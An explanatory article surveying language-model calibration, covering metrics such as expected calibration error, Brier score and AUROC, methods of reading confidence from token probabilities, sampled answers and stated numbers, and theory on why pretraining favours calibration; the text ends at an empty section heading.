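# How well language models' confidence matches their accuracy, across kinds of prompts and stages of training

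## What calibration means for a language model

A language model is calibrated when its confidence in its answers matches how often those answers are right. If it answers a thousand questions with 70% confidence in each, about 700 of the answers should be correct. Statisticians used this idea long before language models existed, usually illustrating it with weather forecasts.

Calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that gets only 30% of its answers right is still calibrated if its confidence in them is 30%. Measuring calibration requires a number for the model's confidence in each answer and a judgment of whether the answer is right. Both are harder to get than in weather forecasting, because a language model produces text rather than forecasts, and much of what people ask it has no single right answer.

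### Next-token probabilities

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the network computes a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary, and a function known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(v)=\frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can choose. At $T=1$ the probabilities are the ones the model learned in training. Lower temperatures concentrate probability on the most likely tokens, and higher ones spread it more evenly. For example, if three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at $T=1$, these become 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02 at $T=0.5$, and 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20 at $T=2$.

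A program then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, pictures the probabilities as pieces of a line laid end to end, with a dart landing on the line at random, so a longer piece is more likely to be hit. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Top-k sampling draws from only the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling, the usual choice in chat systems, draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold such as 0.9. Unless decoding is greedy, the user sees one of several possible answers, drawn at random.

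Entropy measures how widely the probability spreads:

$$H=-\sum_v p(v)\log_2 p(v)$$

The distribution over the three tokens above has an entropy of 1.16 bits at $T=1$, 0.51 bits at $T=0.5$ and 1.47 bits at $T=2$. Low entropy means that probability is concentrated on few outputs.

Probability concentrated on one token is not always well-founded confidence. Changing the temperature did not change the order of the three tokens, so greedy decoding picks the same token at each setting and is right equally often. But the probability of that token ranged from 0.52 to 0.91. If such tokens are right 70% of the time, only the middle setting is calibrated. Training raises the probability of text that people wrote without checking likely tokens against the facts, which is why Aboulalaâ interprets high probability as "typical, not correct".

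### From base model to assistant

In the first and longest stage of training, a model learns only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text rather than answering it. For example, a base model may well follow the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

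Post-training is all the training after that. It draws on three main methods:

- Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model on example requests and responses. It uses the same next-token objective as before, but normally counts only the tokens of the response.
- Preference training starts from judgments of which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict those judgments, and the language model then learns to produce responses that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting far from where it started. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves.
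- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives a reward when a program can confirm the answer, for instance the final number in a maths problem or code that passes its tests.

Instruction tuning raises the probability of each token in an existing text. Preference training and RLVR instead update the model based on evaluations of whole responses. This difference matters for explaining why post-training often harms calibration.

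The mix of post-training methods has changed a lot. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT recipe used about 10,000 instruction examples, then a reward model and RLHF. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million instruction examples and a million preference pairs, followed by a small RLVR stage with about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1's training centred on RLVR. Several 2026 recipes train a group of specialist models and then distil them into one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, says that work on reasoning and agents often skips preference training entirely. Because "post-trained" can refer to such different methods, a result about an RLHF model from 2023 may not apply to a reasoning model from 2026.

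Post-trained models are also trained to take input in a chat template, which wraps each message in special tokens that mark whose turn it is. The prompt ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model generates from there. A base model normally gets plain text, so comparing it with a chat assistant changes both the network and the prompt. To separate the two effects, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, ran each post-trained model with and without the template.

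### Measuring calibration

Confidence is a number from 0 to 1 that stands for the model's probability that an answer is right. There are several ways to read it from a model, and they can disagree. The usual definition of calibration for neural networks is that of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*: out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. In symbols,

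$$P(\text{right}\mid \text{confidence}=p)=p\quad\text{for every }p.$$

A model is overconfident on a set of questions if its average confidence exceeds its accuracy. Discrimination is how well its confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of how high or low the confidence values are.

With a limited number of answers, few may share exactly the same confidence. Researchers therefore sort them into bins, often ten of equal width, and compare average confidence with accuracy inside each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers:

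$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

$B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and $N$ is the number of answers overall. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence $p_i$ and its outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of these bets won, counting ties as half a win, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

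Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at confidence 0.9, of which 42 are right, and 40 at confidence 0.6, of which 24 are right. Accuracy is 0.7 in the first group, 0.2 below the model's confidence, and 0.6 in the second, equal to its confidence. The ECE weights each gap by the group's share of the answers, which gives 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12. For the Brier score, each right answer at 0.9 adds 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81, while at 0.6 they add 0.16 and 0.36. The total is 24.6, or 0.246 per answer.

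A reliability diagram plots the same information, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The example has one point on the diagonal, at (0.6, 0.6), and one well below it, at (0.9, 0.7). Guo and colleagues caution that the diagram doesn't show how many answers each point represents, so a large dip may come from only a few questions.

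Replacing every confidence in the example with 0.66, the model's overall accuracy, lowers the ECE to zero, but a user can no longer tell a safer answer from a riskier one. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports AUROC alongside ECE for this reason. The table compares the original confidences with the constant 0.66 and with a proper correction, which lowers 0.9 to 0.7 and leaves 0.6 unchanged.

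| Confidence on the same 100 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.246 | 0.55 |
| Constant: 0.66 | 0 | 0.224 | 0.50 |
| Corrected: 0.7 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.55 |

The correction doesn't change AUROC, because it keeps the answers in the same order. The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, but here the useless constant scores better than the original and almost as well as the correction. The model's discrimination was weak to begin with, so removing it barely worsens the score. A low Brier score alone is therefore poor evidence that a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

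### Why the same model can get different scores

Only a set of answers can be calibrated, because a single answer is either right or wrong. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines calibration relative to a particular distribution of questions. If harder questions are added to a test on which a model is calibrated, the same model becomes overconfident unless its confidence falls as much as its accuracy.

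A model's confidence can also match its accuracy on average while being far off for each kind of input. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, imagine a classifier that predicts one disease for half of its patients and another disease for the rest, always with confidence 0.6. The first diagnosis is right 20% of the time, and the second is always right. Overall accuracy is 60%, so the ECE is zero, yet the confidence is off by 0.4 for every patient. The same could happen when a language model answers a mixture of history and arithmetic questions.

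A claim that a model is calibrated should specify how its confidence was measured, as well as which questions it was asked. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that one model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated statements about its own certainty, or the reverse.

ECE also depends on how wide the bins are. If 36 of the 40 answers at confidence 0.6 in the example had been right, instead of 24, the ECE with separate bins for the two groups would be 0.24, since one group's confidence would be 0.2 too high and the other's 0.3 too low. With a single bin for all 100 answers, average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.78 and the ECE would be zero, because the opposite errors cancel. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that, for a squared version of the measure and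 with unlimited data, binning can hide error but never add it. With limited data, though, narrow bins can raise ECE by chance. A bin of ten answers will often have one or two more or fewer correct than expected, and these gaps don't cancel across bins because ECE adds their absolute values.

The choice of bins can change the ECE substantially. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for its confidence on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For the same answers and confidences, the ECE was 0.082 with ten equal-width bins, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten bins holding equal numbers of answers. Most of the stated confidences were at a few round values, so a small shift in a bin's edge moved many answers at once. Comparisons seem less sensitive to binning than the absolute figures. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), the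 ECE of one set of confidences ranged from 0.133 to 0.156 under five binning rules, but its rank against two corrected versions never changed. Comparing ECEs from different papers is risky unless they used the same binning rule.

The choice of which answers to score can matter even more. Suppose a model answers four-option questions by putting 0.9 on its top option and splitting the remaining 0.1 evenly, and its top option is right 70% of the time. Scoring only the top option gives an ECE of 0.20. Scoring every option gives 0.10, because the top option's gap of 0.2 now has a quarter of the weight and the other three options have gaps of only 0.067, since each has a confidence of 0.033 and is right 10% of the time. Guo and colleagues score the top answer, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues score all four options. When the four probabilities add up to one, scoring all of them also fixes average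 confidence at 25%, the same as the share of options that are right, so average overconfidence is always zero even if the ECE is not.

### Three kinds of prompt

All these measures require each answer to be marked right or wrong. This is possible for prompts with one right answer, such as multiple-choice questions, short factual questions and maths problems. Programming tasks with tests come close enough, since many different programs may be correct but each one either passes or fails. Calibration in the plain sense applies only to these kinds of prompts.

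Other prompts have many good answers. Someone who asks for a poem about rain would accept thousands of different poems, and the probability of any one of them is tiny. That low probability doesn't show whether the model can write a good poem. Aboulalaâ contrasts the opening "The capital of France is", after which the next-token distribution is sharply peaked, with "The story begins with", after which it is flat. The flatness comes from the variety of possible stories rather than from missing knowledge. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that the standard metrics treat these two sources of uncertainty alike, and that neither "confidence" nor "correct" has a settled definition for open-ended text. A researcher can still compute the metrics by having a grader mark each response as acceptable or not, but they then measure agreement with that grader's threshold. Entropy and the variety of outputs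 can be measured without a grader, but they only describe how concentrated the model's distribution is.

On contested questions, where informed people disagree, treating the majority view as the right answer can give a lower expected calibration error (ECE) to a model that represents people's views less faithfully. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) showed this with sentence pairs from a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence followed from the other. An ideal predictor, built to reproduce the human split on every pair, had an accuracy of 1.00 because its top answer always matched the majority. But its confidence was lower wherever people disagreed, and its ECE was 0.25. RoBERTa, an ordinary trained classifier with an accuracy of 0.74, had a lower ECE of 0.14. Adjusting RoBERTa's temperature cut its ECE to 0.03 but barely brought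 it closer to the human judgments, with the average distance falling from 0.26 to 0.22.

Those were judgments about language. The case against using the majority answer as the answer key is stronger for a question such as whether a country should admit more immigrants, because majority support does not make a policy correct. Researchers can still measure how often a model takes the same side when the question is reworded (its stance consistency), how concentrated its answers are, or how closely they match survey results. None of these measures calibration. A model that takes the same side every time has highly concentrated answers, but calling it overconfident would require an accuracy to compare with that concentration.

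A question's topic alone does not determine what kind of prompt it is. "Which party won the most seats in the election?" is a political question with one right answer, while people with no political stake can disagree about whether a remark was sarcastic.

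## Reading confidence from probabilities, repeated answers and stated numbers

A researcher can estimate a model's confidence in an answer by reading the probabilities it computes, asking the same question repeatedly and seeing how much the answers agree, or asking the model to state how confident it is. The choice often depends on access, because commercial providers may return only the model's text, or probabilities for only the most likely tokens.

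| Method | What the researcher reads | Access needed | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | Probability of the token that gives the answer, such as the letter B | Token probabilities | One answer |
| Sequence probability | Product or average of the probabilities of all tokens in the answer | Token probabilities | One answer |
| Semantic confidence and semantic entropy | How sampled answers divide by meaning | Text | Often five to twenty answers, plus comparisons between them |
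| P(True) | Probability of "true" when the prompt asks whether an answer is right | Token probabilities | One answer and a short check |
| Stated confidence | A number or phrase in the model's reply | Text | One answer, sometimes with a follow-up |

### Token and sequence probabilities

Confidence is simplest to read from a multiple-choice question. The prompt lists the options with letters and ends with "Answer:", and the researcher reads the probability the model gives each letter as the next token. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tried this on Anthropic's base models. The largest, with 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), was well calibrated across the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt began with five solved examples.

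Labeling the options with letters helps because each letter stands for an answer however it is worded. Without a list of options, the probability of correctly naming the first US president would be split among "Washington", "George Washington" and longer versions. But a letter's probability is only relative to the other options listed. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely.

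For a free-form answer $s$ to a question $x$, the probability of the exact text is the product of its token probabilities, each of which depends on the tokens before it:

$$p(s\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})$$

Longer answers therefore tend to get lower values. Five tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.59, and ten such tokens give 0.35. Length normalisation removes this effect by taking the geometric mean:

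$$\bar p(s\mid x)=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})\Big)$$

Both answers now score 0.9. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that this correction has little theoretical justification and amounts to assuming that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones. In their tests it made a large difference on CoQA, where answers to questions about a passage vary in length, but none on TriviaQA, where answers to trivia questions are mostly a word or a short phrase.

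Averaging can also obscure a low probability on the one token that matters. Suppose a model wrongly writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney", with each word a single token, and gives a probability of 0.99 to each of the first five words and 0.2 to "Sydney". The product is 0.19, but the length-normalised value is 0.76 because the first five words raise the average.

The plain product has a different problem, which is that the probability of one exact sentence understates confidence in its meaning. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Neither of the first two sentences has a probability above 0.5, but they mean the same thing, so the probability of that meaning is 0.9. In general, the probability of a meaning $c$ is a sum over every sentence that expresses it:

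$$p(c\mid x)=\sum_{s\in c}p(s\mid x)$$

This sum is larger than the probability of any single wording if the model gives some probability to more than one. Researchers estimate the sum by sampling, because nobody can list every possible wording.

### Agreement among sampled answers

Suppose a researcher asks a model "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times at temperature 1. Seven of the answers mean Canberra, two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. Semantic confidence is the share with the most common meaning, here 0.7. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over meanings:

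$$H=-(0.7\ln 0.7+0.2\ln 0.2+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.80\text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms, and 0.80 nats equals 1.16 bits. The entropy would be zero if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 nats if each had a different meaning.

Wording matters here too. If four of the seven correct answers were "Canberra", two were "It's Canberra" and one was "The capital is Canberra", the most common exact text would make up only 0.4 of all answers. If each wrong city appeared in only one wording, the entropy over exact texts would be 1.47 nats, nearly twice the entropy over meanings.

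The researcher therefore has to group the answers first. Kuhn and colleagues used a small classifier that predicts whether one text follows from another. They put two answers in the same group if each followed from the other, given the question. Checked against 300 hand-labelled answers, the classifier was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Ten answers require at most 45 comparisons, which take little compute compared with generating the answers. Their version of semantic entropy added up the sentence probabilities in each group, so it needed token probabilities. Counting the answers in each group instead, as in the Canberra example, requires only the text.

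Semantic entropy was tested on OPT, a family of base models, with ten answers to each question. On TriviaQA, the largest model's answers had an average of 3.89 distinct meanings when it was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, compared with 0.79 and 0.66 for a count of distinct meanings. Entropy is not a probability of being right, so these results measure only discrimination. Semantic confidence runs from 0 to 1, so it can also be scored for calibration.

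Both measures depend on how the researcher samples. At a temperature near zero, all ten answers will usually be the same, so semantic confidence will be 1 whether or not the answer is right. Kuhn and colleagues got the best discrimination on TriviaQA at a temperature of 0.5, because lower settings gave too little variety and higher ones too many mistakes. Ten samples also give only a rough estimate. If the model gives Canberra as its answer 70% of the time, the share in ten samples will typically be off by about 14 percentage points.

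Sampling more answers does not help detect an error that the model makes every time. A model that wrongly answers "Sydney" every time has a semantic confidence of 1 and an entropy of zero. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) therefore presents the method as a way to detect confabulations, which are arbitrary wrong answers. These are only a subset of hallucinations, which include any false or unsupported output.

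### P(True)

P(True) turns a free-form answer into a multiple-choice question. The model answers as usual, then receives a second prompt with the question, its answer, and two options for judging that answer, (A) true or (B) false. The confidence is the probability of "(A)" divided by the total for both options. The answer's wording matters less than it would if the model had to reproduce it.

Kadavath and colleagues tested this on trivia, arithmetic, school maths problems, programming and passage completion. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly close to 0.5. Adding twenty examples of answers marked true or false made it reasonably calibrated. The examples improved calibration more than discrimination, so they seem mainly to have put the values on the right scale. However, someone has to mark the examples, and the model has to process them with every question.

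Showing the model other possible answers before it judged one also improved results on all the short-answer tasks, but helped less with maths solutions and programs. In one prompt about the third US president, the model saw five of its own sampled answers, including Thomas Jefferson twice, before judging whether "James Monroe" was right. Models find it harder to check their own answers than answers written by people, partly because they tend to rate their own as more plausible.

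P(True) is only as reliable as the model's ability to check an answer. Kuhn and colleagues found it far worse than semantic entropy at separating right answers from wrong ones, but they used smaller models than the original P(True) study, and ten examples instead of twenty.

### Stated confidence

The easiest method is to ask the model how confident it is. A researcher can ask for an answer and the probability that it is correct in a single reply, or ask for the probability in a follow-up. The researcher can also ask for several guesses with a probability for each, or for a phrase such as "highly likely" and then convert it into a number. This requires only the model's text output. But the stated number is also generated text, and it may not match the probability that the model gives that answer. For example, a model could answer "Sydney" in two of ten samples and write "95%" after it each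 time.

The early evidence was encouraging. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested five preference-trained models on TriviaQA, the science questions of SciQ, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. They reported that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the models' own probabilities. Many of these models did not reveal token probabilities, so the comparison was actually with semantic confidence, estimated from ten samples. The results for GPT-4 show the pattern:

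| ECE for GPT-4 | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic confidence, ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated confidence, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated confidence, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

That paper's definition of ECE mentions squared gaps, so it is safest to compare these values only with each other. Asking for four guesses helped most on the harder tests, perhaps because writing down alternatives leaves less probability for the first guess. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not help. The advantage of stated confidence varied by model. For Anthropic's Claude 1, stated confidence with one guess had a higher ECE than semantic confidence on SciQ (0.265 against 0.216), and the results for Llama 2 were mixed.

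*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reported worse results when models were simply asked for an answer and a confidence. Across eight tests of reasoning and specialist knowledge, most stated values were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and accuracy was much lower. The average ECE was 0.377 for GPT-3.5 and 0.180 for GPT-4. Discrimination was also weak, with average AUROCs of 0.551 and 0.627. In one case, GPT-4 reasoned step by step through GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and stated 100% every time. It got 93.6% right, so its ECE was only 0.064, but its confidence was the same for right and wrong answers and so couldn't be used to find errors.

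These findings are compatible because stated confidence can be better calibrated than semantic confidence and still be overconfident, as GPT-4 was on TruthfulQA. The prompt matters too. When Xiong and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for several guesses in one reply, the average ECE over five tests was 0.178, about the same as the 0.187 they got from agreement among five sampled answers. Agreement was better at ranking, with an average AUROC of 0.730 against 0.652, and the gap was much wider on GSM8K, at 0.927 against 0.585. However, measuring agreement took five replies instead of one, and the computation grows in proportion to the number of samples.

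They also tried combining the two kinds of evidence. GPT-4 produced five ranked lists of guesses for each question, and an algorithm found the probabilities that best explained the order of the guesses. The average ECE fell to 0.069, from 0.120 for agreement alone. The AUROC rose only slightly, from 0.669 to 0.676.

### How confidence responds to rewording

A confidence value can score well on the usual measures without depending on the answer. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Calibration Is Not Enough* with a simulation in which each question had its own chance of being answered correctly. A method that always reported that chance, whatever the answer, had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. But it would give "Canberra" and "Sydney" the same confidence as answers to the same question, so it wouldn't help in choosing between them.

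They then compared ten real methods on eleven models, using 1,000 test questions from each of four factual question sets. The methods fall into four groups:

- Four use output probabilities: length-normalised sequence probability, the same value after Platt scaling (a correction fitted to answers already marked right or wrong), a variant known as boosted probability, and P(True).
- Stated confidence comes from a follow-up prompt.
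- Calib1 is a separate classifier that reads the text of the question and answer.
- Four use the network's internal activations. Two of them, the attention score and the hidden score, are summary statistics. The other two are probes: P(IK), short for "I know", reads the end of the question, and SAPLMA reads the end of the answer.

The comparison left out semantic confidence and other sampling methods, because the tests themselves compare confidence across several sampled answers.

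In the first test, robustness, Xia and colleagues asked the same question with ten different instructions, such as "Answer the question" and "Provide an answer for the question", with various requests to be brief. They measured how much the confidence varied among the versions that led to an equivalent answer. In the second test, stability, they sampled ten answers to a single prompt at temperature 0.7 and measured how much the confidence varied among answers with the most common meaning. Both scores are 1 minus the average standard deviation, so 1 means no variation.

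The third test, sensitivity, compared confidence in answers with the most common meaning and answers with the least common meaning. The score is the average gap in confidence between the two groups minus the average gap within the larger group, ignoring the sign. If every "Canberra" answer got 0.9 and the "Melbourne" answer got 0.3, the sensitivity for that question would be 0.6. The table gives the range across the four question sets, averaged over models.

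| Method | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability, length-normalised | 0.08–0.40 | 0.68–0.84 | 0.94–0.95 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.16–0.20 |
| The same after Platt scaling | 0.10–0.28 | 0.68–0.84 | 0.99 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.03–0.05 |
| Boosted probability | 0.18–0.58 | 0.71–0.86 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.01–0.07 |
| P(True) | 0.15–0.35 | 0.70–0.80 | 0.93–0.95 | 0.94–0.97 | 0.18–0.28 |
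| Stated confidence | 0.15–0.61 | 0.60–0.66 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.03–0.08 |
| Calib1 | 0.06–0.10 | 0.60–0.78 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.06–0.07 |
| Attention score | 0.02–0.05 | 0.55–0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.02–0.05 |
| Hidden score | 0.02–0.05 | 0.52–0.61 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.02–0.04 |
| P(IK) | 0.06–0.20 | 0.64–0.82 | 0.96–0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| SAPLMA | 0.14–0.26 | 0.67–0.88 | 0.86–0.92 | 0.89–0.95 | 0.10–0.23 |

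Nearly all the methods were robust and stable. Only sequence probability, P(True) and SAPLMA changed much when the meaning of the answer changed. P(IK) could not change, because it is computed without the answer. Stated confidence barely changed, and it was also badly calibrated on three of the four question sets. The attention and hidden scores, which were fitted to marked answers, had the two lowest ECEs but barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

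The sensitivity score has weaknesses too. Platt scaling leaves the AUROC unchanged here but cuts sensitivity by about three quarters, because it brings the values closer together. A low score may therefore reflect a narrow range of values more than missing information. The score also doesn't measure whether confidence moves in the right direction. On a question about which lens is thicker at its edges, Llama 3.3 stated a confidence of 1.00 in the wrong answer, "Convex", and 0.00 in the right one, "Concave", and still received the maximum sensitivity of 1.00.

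In a further check that supports the main finding, Xia and colleagues separated cases where both meanings were right or both wrong from cases where only one was right. P(True) had a sensitivity of 0.231 in the first group and 0.347 in the second. Stated confidence had sensitivities of 0.084 and 0.089, so it hardly responded even when the change of meaning turned a right answer into a wrong one.

The main test also overstates how robust stated confidence is, because it reworded only the request for an answer. Xia and colleagues then reworded the request for confidence, using different scales, terms such as "certainty", and phrases in place of numbers. Robustness fell from 0.986 to 0.913, and smaller models had more trouble with these changes.

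The weak results for stated confidence may not apply to every model. On GPT-4o, the only commercial model in the comparison, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.258 and an AUROC of 0.701, about level with sequence probability at 0.264 and 0.678. The much lower ECEs that Dai and Wang measured for GPT-5.2 also came from stated confidence, although on a multiple-choice test.

### Confidence signals and problem difficulty

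One simulated method reported only a question's difficulty. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured how much real confidence signals reflect difficulty, using two sets of 500 maths problems, HARP and E2H-AMC. They defined a problem's difficulty as the share of other models, out of a group of eight, that got it wrong. They then computed the rank correlation between difficulty and each signal, where 1 would mean that the signal ranked the problems in exactly the same order as difficulty did.

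One signal, inconsistency under rewording, was the share of mismatched pairs among the model's answers to seven versions of a problem, including a Chinese translation and a dialogue. Its average correlation with difficulty was 0.53 on HARP and 0.56 on E2H-AMC. Semantic entropy reached 0.51 on both. Solution length did about as well, at 0.57 and 0.49, though it does not measure confidence. The average entropy of the next-token distribution had correlations of only 0.24 and 0.26. That average covers every token in the solution, including routine phrasing and formatting, which may dilute the entropy at the steps where the model could have gone wrong.

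Stated confidence was in between. Asking for a number gave correlations of 0.39 and 0.29, and asking for a phrase gave 0.29 and 0.34. These prompts asked the model how likely it was to solve the problem, without showing it an answer, so they measured a forecast more than confidence in a particular answer. The number of models also differed between signals, so small differences in rank mean little.

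The stronger signals were correlated with difficulty even among problems that a model answered correctly. On those problems, the average correlation was 0.49 for inconsistency under rewording and 0.44 for semantic entropy. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B correctly answered the original wording of a HARP problem with a difficulty of 0.75. Over seven rewordings, it chose the right option twice and the same wrong option three times, and gave no usable answer twice.

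A signal that correlates strongly with how difficult problems are for other models isn't necessarily calibrated, because that difficulty is different from the chance that a particular answer is right. Consistency under rewording also had modest practical value. Bao and colleagues used it to decide which problems to pass from a small model to GPT-5.5. They passed on problems with middling consistency, because earlier results suggested that a stronger model gains little on the easiest problems and often fails on the hardest. Accuracy was 0.3 to 4.4 percentage points higher than with the best alternative rule, and three of the four gains were below one point.

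## Theory: why predicting text favours calibration and maximising reward need not

Pretraining lowers a model's log loss on text, while preference training and RLVR raise its expected reward. Log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. Expected reward is highest when all the probability is on the answer that earns the most on average, even if that answer is often wrong. Real models reach neither optimum exactly, so theory alone cannot determine how calibrated they are, though it does predict where training should produce calibration and where nothing in the training would.

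### Why log loss favours true frequencies

Log loss, also called cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The token losses in an answer add up to the negative logarithm of the whole answer's probability, because that probability is the product of the token probabilities.

Suppose a model cannot tell the questions in some large group apart, so it gives the same probabilities for all of them. Answer $i$ is right for a share $q_i$ of the questions, and the model gives it probability $p_i$. The expected loss is

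$$L(p)=-\sum_i q_i\ln p_i=-\sum_i q_i\ln q_i+\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the true frequencies, which the model cannot change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Because $\ln x\le x-1$, with equality only at $x=1$, it is never negative:

$$\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}\;\ge\;-\sum_i q_i\Big(\frac{p_i}{q_i}-1\Big)=\sum_i q_i-\sum_i p_i=0$$

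The loss is therefore lowest when $p_i=q_i$ for every answer. If A is right for 60% of the questions and B for 40%, assigning A a probability of 0.6 gives an expected loss of 0.673 nats. A probability of 0.5 raises the expected loss only to 0.693, but 0.9 raises it to 0.984, because the loss on each question where B is right is then 2.30 nats.

A model that learned to tell some of these questions apart could lower its loss further by becoming more accurate. For the questions it couldn't separate, it could still do no better than match the frequencies in the training text. But where people mostly write down a misconception, matching the text means being confident in something false. Nakkiran and colleagues name TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, as a case where their theory doesn't require base models to be calibrated.

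### Calibration as the absence of an easy improvement

No real model reaches the lowest possible loss. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (November 2025), Nakkiran and colleagues rely on the weaker condition that no simple adjustment to the model would lower its loss.

They use semantic confidence and count the model as right if its most likely meaning matches the reference answer. The mathematics also holds for any other rule that sorts answers into a limited number of groups.

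Now take all the questions on which the model has semantic confidence $v$, and suppose that it is right on a share $a$ of them. One possible adjustment is to multiply the probability of every answer with the top meaning by $e^{\tau}$, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to one again. A negative $\tau$ lowers confidence, and a positive one raises it. The average loss changes by

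$$\Delta(\tau)=\ln\big(1-v+v\,e^{\tau}\big)-a\,\tau$$

The logarithm comes from the rescaling and applies to every question. The term $a\tau$ comes from the questions where the reference answer has the top meaning. The slope of this curve at $\tau=0$ is $v-a$. If confidence exceeds accuracy, a small negative $\tau$ lowers the loss, and if confidence is below accuracy, a small positive $\tau$ lowers it. When the two are equal, the slope is zero, and because the curve is convex, no adjustment of any size lowers the loss.

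For example, with confidence 0.7 and accuracy 0.6, the best adjustment is $\tau=-0.44$, which lowers confidence to 0.6 and saves 0.023 nats per question. More generally, Nakkiran and colleagues let $\tau$ vary with confidence and prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on meanings if and only if no such adjustment lowers its loss.

They also prove an approximate version. For log loss, it implies that a model with a calibration error of 0.1 could lower its loss by at least 0.02 nats per question. This guaranteed reduction shrinks with the square of the error, so it is only 0.0008 nats for an error of 0.02. Training on text may therefore do little to remove the last few percentage points of miscalibration.

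Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use a simpler form of the same reasoning. They rescale the probabilities of all outputs above a single probability threshold, and show that the slope of the loss equals the difference between the model's total probability for those outputs and their true share. As they point out, a match at one threshold is weaker than a low ECE, which covers every level of confidence.

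### Predicting an answer before writing it

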